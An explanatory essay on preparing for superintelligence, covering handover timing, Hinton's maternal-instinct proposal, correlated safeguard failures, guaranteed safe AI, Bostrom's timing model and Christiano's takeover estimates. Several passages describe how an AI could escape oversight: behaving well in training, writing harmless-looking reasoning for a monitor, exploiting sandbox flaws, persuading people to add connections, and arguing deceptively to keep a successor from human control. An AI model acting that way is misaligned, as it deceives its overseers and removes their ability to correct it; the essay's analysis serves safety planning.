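The value of waiting depends on how dangerous the wait is. Suppose a handover today would have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and 50 years of study would reduce this to 1%. Suppose also that human rule carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, and that a good AI ruler would end this risk. Handing over now gives a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and waiting gives 0.999^50 × 0.99, or about 94%. At a risk of 0.2% a year, the two choices would be about equal, and at 1% a year, waiting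 would give only about 60%.

The case for ever handing over control also depends on human rule staying dangerous. If the yearly risk under human rule never fell, even a risky handover would eventually look better, but people who could keep reducing that risk might never need to hand over control. This comparison considers only survival and gives no weight to self-government.

The economist Robin Hanson objects that a long reflection would need something like a world government to stop anyone from acting early, and that such a government might never let the reflection end. Companies are also unlikely to wait 50 years if they can't agree to wait a few months.

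Parekh would rather have billions of AIs working for eight billion people than one or two in charge. If each person had an AI that represented them, no single system would need everyone's trust, and many others could counter a bad one. But the number of AIs matters less than who makes them. If three companies supplied them all, a faulty update could change whose interests billions of assistants serve overnight.

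At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton made a more unusual proposal, that developers should stop trying to keep AI submissive and instead give it something like maternal instincts. He said a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. The baby can't force its mother to do anything, but she finds its crying hard to ignore and wants it to thrive. Hinton expects that most superintelligent AIs that cared about people this way wouldn't want to remove the instinct, even if they could rewrite themselves, because they wouldn't want people to die.

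This fits Bostrom's view that safety must ultimately depend on what the machine wants. It would also protect people who had become too weak to protect themselves, which an off switch can't do. But a baby controls little beyond getting food and comfort, and its mother decides where it lives and when it sleeps. Babies also grow up and start making those decisions, whereas people might never catch up with a superintelligence. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

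Hinton admits he doesn't know how to build such an AI. Evolution shaped maternal care over millions of years in animals whose young would otherwise have died, yet some mothers still abandon their babies. Developers could reward a model for acting as though it cared, but they would still have to find out whether it actually cared.

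## What can preparation change, and what can it not guarantee?

Whether people mean to keep control of a superintelligence or to hand it over, they need good evidence about what it will do before it becomes too powerful to correct. Preparation is the technical, institutional and social work that people do before superintelligence exists to improve how its arrival goes. The argument that preparation can raise the chance of a good outcome without guaranteeing one runs as follows:

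1. The outcome depends partly on things people can change beforehand, such as the quality of their safety methods and how quickly they can stop a dangerous project.
2. Improving these things therefore raises the chance of a good outcome.
3. Any finite amount of preparation relies on tests of earlier or restricted systems, and on assumptions that connect those tests to the system people finally release.
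4. People can't fully test a superintelligence in the situation that matters most, where it could overpower everyone, because failing that test would be the catastrophe.
5. Some chance of failure therefore remains, however much people prepare.

We can't tell from this conclusion how large the remaining risk is. It could be tiny, as it is for most bridges. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reports that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers still can't guarantee that a new bridge will stand, but they made collapse more than sixty times less likely. However, they had many collapses to learn from, and people may not have that chance with superintelligence.

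Testing alone can miss flaws that would cause many failures in wide use. Suppose an AI system passes 1,000 tests chosen at random from the situations it will meet. A system that fails 0.3% of the time would still pass all 1,000 about one time in twenty, so the tests can't confidently rule out a failure rate that high. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

Even this calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's record of a million miles without trouble would become less informative if human drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got past its safety precautions within a day of its release. A superintelligence would change the world around it far more than a car does, and it might also be able to tell tests from real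 use.

### What each kind of preparation could change

Technical preparation can make it less likely that a system has dangerous aims, and more likely that people will notice if it does. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) at Google DeepMind, doesn't expect any current line of research to produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Researchers could therefore use it more confidently to stop a system than to approve one.

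Institutional preparation affects what happens after somebody finds a problem. It includes deciding who may halt a release, protecting models from theft and negotiating limits with other countries. Social preparation affects whether the public will support a costly halt, and whether people could run hospitals and power stations without the AI or recover from an attack by it.

These kinds of preparation depend on each other. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a new system is dangerous, that tests detect the danger half the time, and that the company heeds a warning half the time. The company will release a dangerous system unless the tests detect the danger and it heeds the warning, so the chance that it releases a dangerous system is 30%.

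| Preparation | Tests detect the danger | Company heeds the warning | Chance of releasing a dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Better tests | 90% | 50% | 22% |
| Firmer rules | 50% | 90% | 22% |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 7.6% |

Either improvement alone lowers the risk by 8 percentage points, but the two together lower it by more than 22. If society could also recover from half of these releases, the chance of lasting disaster would fall to 3.8%. A laboratory that has excellent tests but is unwilling to act on them wastes much of its effort. This partly happened at OpenAI, where one team noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

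### Safeguards that fail together

AI companies increasingly combine several imperfect safeguards, an approach that safety engineers call defence in depth. For example, a company might train a system to have good aims, have a monitor read its reasoning, and keep it off the internet. Suppose any one of these safeguards is enough to prevent a disaster, and each fails 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

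Now suppose that 10% of the time, some common cause defeats all three. For each safeguard still to fail 20% of the time overall, it must fail in one-ninth of the remaining cases, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance that all three fail is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101,

or about 10%, nearly thirteen times as high as before. An engineer who tested each safeguard separately would find a 20% failure rate in both cases and might not suspect any difference.

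| Safeguards | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards | 0.8% |
| Three with a common cause of failure | 10.1% |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same weakness | 10.0% |
| The same three, plus an independent one that fails half the time | 5.1% |

Adding an independent safeguard halves the risk, even though it is much less reliable than a fourth safeguard of the same kind, which would hardly help. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) likewise argues that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from most others to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

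Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, including sudden jumps in capability, early deception, and collusion between AI systems. The techniques that are cheapest to use today, such as training on human or AI feedback, share almost all their weaknesses. Debate between AI systems and representation engineering, which adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, complement each other better. But all the techniques except Bengio's Scientist AI could fail if a system's good behaviour in training didn't carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on judgment rather than measured failure rates, so it can't establish whether the probability of the common cause in the example should be 10% or 1%.

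A far more capable AI could cause several safeguards to fail at once. A fire or an earthquake could too, but the AI could look for ways to do it. A superintelligence trying to escape might behave well in training, write harmless-looking reasoning for the monitor and find a flaw in the software that kept it off the internet. The same ability would help it defeat all three safeguards, which their designers would have tested only against weaker systems. Safeguards are more likely to remain independent if some of them don't depend on outwitting the AI. For example, people could leave out a physical connection, though the AI could still persuade them to add one.

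### The attempt to prove a system safe

Dalrymple and colleagues want stronger assurance than tests can give. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions would affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks that the AI's behaviour meets the specification in the world model, and produces a proof, or a bound on the chance of failure, that others can inspect.

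An AI that balances a power grid could work this way. The world model would describe how power stations, cables and customers respond to each instruction, and the specification might require the voltage to stay within certain limits. An instruction would go through only if the verifier could show that it would keep the voltage within those limits. Otherwise a simpler controller would take over. The halting-problem proof doesn't rule this out, because the verifier may reject any instruction it can't verify.

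The world model doesn't have to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the paper's co-authors, explains that a model can leave a temperature uncertain as long as it correctly predicts that it will stay below 50 degrees. It can also allow for a range of human responses instead of predicting one. Engineers can monitor the real system and switch to a backup if it departs from the model.

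Even so, the proof covers only the model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues show that, in a simple case where the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. After 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 37% if ε is 0.1%, and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. A guarantee can therefore be very useful over a short period but weak over a long one, which is a problem for anyone who wants permanent control. Designers can verify the system again periodically, but errors in the model can still add up.

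Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is the main written criticism. Dickson points out that engineers who verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander showed that the program would run as designed. They had not proved that the spacecraft would land, or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. A proof about a superintelligence could likewise leave out a hardware fault, a mistaken measurement or a person the modelers didn't anticipate. Better physics would not fill all of these gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics couldn't be used to determine whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells.

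In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so people can examine them. That makes the method a better way to argue for safety, but people still have to argue that the assumptions are true.

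Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow. An AI needs to understand only one route to harm in order to cause it, whereas a model that guarantees safety has to cover every route. The AI's own model might also be accurate but impossible for people to check. And a specification for a general-purpose system would have to define harm, so Russell's objection that people can't write down everything they care about applies here too.

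Events since 2024 have helped the verifier more than the other two parts. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, funds a programme called Safeguarded AI that Dalrymple started. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme dropped its plan to build specialised AI of its own because frontier AI was improving so fast, and put more into mathematical tools that any AI could use. Ammann, the programme's current director, reports in *Safeguarded AI* that this change redirected £18 million. Now that AI can write proofs quickly, she expects the remaining trust to depend on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

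ARIA's programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Verified software would remove some of the flaws that a hostile AI could exploit, so this work could lower the risk even if nobody proves a superintelligence safe. But the change of plan suggests that getting institutions to agree was at least as hard as the mathematics of verification.

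### How long is it worth waiting?

Preparation takes time, and meanwhile people die of disease and old age that a superintelligence might have found ways to treat. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares deciding when to build superintelligence to deciding when to have risky heart surgery. A patient may want to wait for a better surgeon, but could die of the disease first.

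He considers only the interests of people who are already alive. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, and so would live about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97.1%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33.3%.

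This compares launching now with never launching. People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delay that would maximise life expectancy in each case:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
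| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The reductions are relative, so a 10% reduction lowers a 50% risk to 45%. The pattern follows from a rough calculation. People in Bostrom's model have 40 years left on average, so one in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year. When the risk is 50%, a year of 10% progress raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative increase of 10%, which clearly outweighs the 2.5% lost to deaths. When the risk is 20%, the same progress raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of 2.5%, which about equals the loss. Waiting is therefore worthwhile until the risk falls to roughly 20%. A long wait makes sense only when progress is moderate, because very slow progress achieves too little to justify waiting at all and very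 fast progress soon lowers the risk enough to stop.

Bostrom adds that safety research may speed up once developers have the actual system to study, because some of the work is possible only then. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers build the system quickly and then take time before releasing it. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months after developers have the system, at 25% for another year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause before release is about four months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

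Bostrom also replaces the fixed date with a rule that depends on test results, so a system launches early if it keeps passing its tests and later if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly increases the risk. He notes that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers let the results change their plans.

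The model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which is questionable because it overstates deaths in the first years of waiting. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the rough calculation above would favour waiting until the risk was near 7%, not 20%, although the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. His conclusions also change if people care less about distant years. With a 50% risk that never falls, the model favours launching immediately, but when he discounts the future by 3% a year, it favours never launching.

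These calculations give no weight to future generations or self-government. If an AI took permanent control of a healthy and long-lived population, that would count as a complete success in the model. The model can therefore help estimate how long people should wait in order to live longest, but it is of little use for deciding how long to wait to stay in control.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper expects people to repeat the surgery comparison as a reason to hurry and forget the assumptions behind it. A reply to the discussion defends the approach as one component of a more complicated moral view, useful to study separately. The commenter and the reply may both be right, since Bostrom states which considerations he has left out,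 but people usually repeat slogans without the qualifications.

The paper is less of a reversal than it may seem, because *Superintelligence 27*, another of the reading-group guides to Bostrom's 2014 book, already notes that concern for people alive today favours speed. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026), the dangers he lists include secret projects, military competition, and a stockpile of computing power that makes later progress more explosive.

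### Christiano's estimates

Paul Christiano thinks people have very little time left to prepare. He told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. At full speed, he also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year. If only a superintelligence could take over, dividing the first full-speed figure by the second gives a more than 30% chance that a superintelligence built within the year would take over. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if people go ahead at full speed.

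These are one expert's judgments, and there are no past superintelligences to check them against. Christiano has unusually relevant experience, having led alignment work at OpenAI and AI safety at a US government institute. He recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. In a lecture that month, he declined to put a number on the chance of catastrophe, but said that whether it was 5%, 50% or 90%, it was credible enough that people needed to prepare for it.

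Much of his worry is about institutional failures. If a laboratory built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, he thinks there is a good chance that it would leak or be stolen. The laboratory could then lose the ability to slow down just when it saw that something was wrong. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He also doubts that their risk assessment methods are mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong.

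Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of working, but the overall odds could still be good. If three approaches each had an independent 50% chance of working, and any one was enough, the chance of all three failing would be only 12.5%. But Dung and Mai's comparison suggests that the approaches companies use would often fail together. People would also need to know which approach had worked.

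### Leaving the hardest part to AI

Christiano hopes that AI can finish the alignment work. Developers would have trusted models do safety research, apply the results to a stronger model, and repeat. If this worked, preparation could speed up along with the danger. Thousands of AI systems might do decades of research in the few most critical months, and they could study a real system instead of guessing about it.

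The difficulty is knowing which results to believe. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 alignment methods, of which 50 would work on a superintelligence. Human reviewers accept 90% of the methods that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't. That gives them 45 good methods and 190 bad ones, so a method they accept has only a 19% chance of working. If the AI systems produced ten times as many proposals of the same quality, the chance would still be 19%. But if reviewers accepted only 1% of the bad methods, the chance would rise to about 83%.

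Better checking therefore matters more here than faster research, and humans could improve their checking in advance. Some results are easy to check, such as a proof or a bug in a monitoring program. Others, such as an argument that a stronger model will stay honest after it gains power, may persuade reviewers without being true. A model that wanted to keep its successor out of human control would have a reason to write such arguments. Even a well-meaning model could mislead reviewers if its training had rewarded work that looked good to them.

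Timing is another problem, because AI that can do alignment research can probably also do research that makes AI more capable. If both kinds of research speed up tenfold, safety research doesn't gain on capabilities research. It gains only if companies reserve enough computing power for safety and hold back capabilities until researchers have solved the safety problems. Using AI to finish alignment research therefore makes institutional preparation more important.

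### When preparation makes things worse

Preparation can create false confidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) argues that most current language models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. A company that considered only how well current models are aligned might release a stronger system sooner than it would have without any alignment research.

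Safety methods can also speed up AI development. Christiano's method of training on human feedback was meant to make models behave as people wanted. Dung and Mai point out that it also makes models more useful, which is one reason it became a standard part of building commercial models. The extra sales then paid for the development of more capable models.

A safety technique can increase risk even when it works as intended. Suppose a developer will launch a system only if the chance of catastrophe is 10% or less. Its system has a 20% risk, so it waits. If researchers then publish a technique that halves the risk, the developer launches, and the public faces a 10% risk from a system that previously posed none. For this reason, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, since selfish actors may accept greater risks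 than humanity should.

If the developer would have launched at a 20% risk anyway, the same technique halves that risk. Which effect is larger depends on how much developers are holding back over safety concerns. At present they seem to be holding back very little, since Anthropic's six-week training delay was unusual enough to be news. Technical safety work is therefore probably still helpful on balance, but it would become more dangerous if fear were the main thing stopping a launch.

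Researchers may also prepare for the wrong kind of AI. In a 2016 essay, Christiano argued for studying "prosaic" artificial general intelligence, which people might build without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He rejected the excuse that researchers would know how to handle the problem when it arose. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, says his approach became more or less the standard one. It has proved useful so far because today's systems recognisably developed from the methods of 2016. A superintelligence designed by other AI systems might not develop from them. Henry says his tools for reading models depend on models representing concepts as directions in a mathematical space, and he would need different tools if that stopped being true.

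### Is preparation useless?

Preparation might change whether superintelligence destroys humanity. A fatalist might object that if superintelligence is going to destroy humanity, preparation won't help, and if it isn't, nobody needs to prepare. Ancient philosophers called this the idle argument. Their example was a sick man who sees no point in calling a doctor because he will either recover or not, even though he might recover because he called one.

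Even very pessimistic researchers usually avoid this mistake. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Though pessimistic about technical preparation, they think institutional preparation, in the form of a sufficiently aggressive policy response, can avert extinction.

A stronger argument for fatalism is that competition will cancel every gain, because developers will always take as much risk as they can get away with. That would be a good reason to doubt preparation that only makes each system a bit safer, but not rules that change how much risk developers can get away with.

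Preparation can be worth a lot even if it changes the odds only slightly. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. If a government values each life at $1 million, well below the figures American regulators use, a $100 billion programme would be worthwhile for lowering the chance of extinction by one in 80,000, even without counting future generations.

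A delay needs a stronger justification because it can lead to deaths as well as cost money. If superintelligence would have prevented all 62 million deaths in a year, postponing it for that year would save more lives than were lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. People who also care about future generations, or about keeping control, would accept a delay for a smaller reduction in that risk. If superintelligence would take longer to cure disease, the delay would lead to fewer deaths, so a smaller reduction would be enough to justify it.

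These calculations can justify almost anything if people can make up the size of the benefit. Nobody could measure a one-in-80,000 change in the chance of extinction, and a programme that slightly encouraged an AI race could easily increase that chance instead. Large spending is easier to defend when there is a clear explanation of how it reduces the risk, when someone can check whether it is working, and when it would be useful anyway. Secure software and hospitals that can run without AI meet those conditions better than most alignment research, but they would protect people against only some of the things a superintelligence could do.
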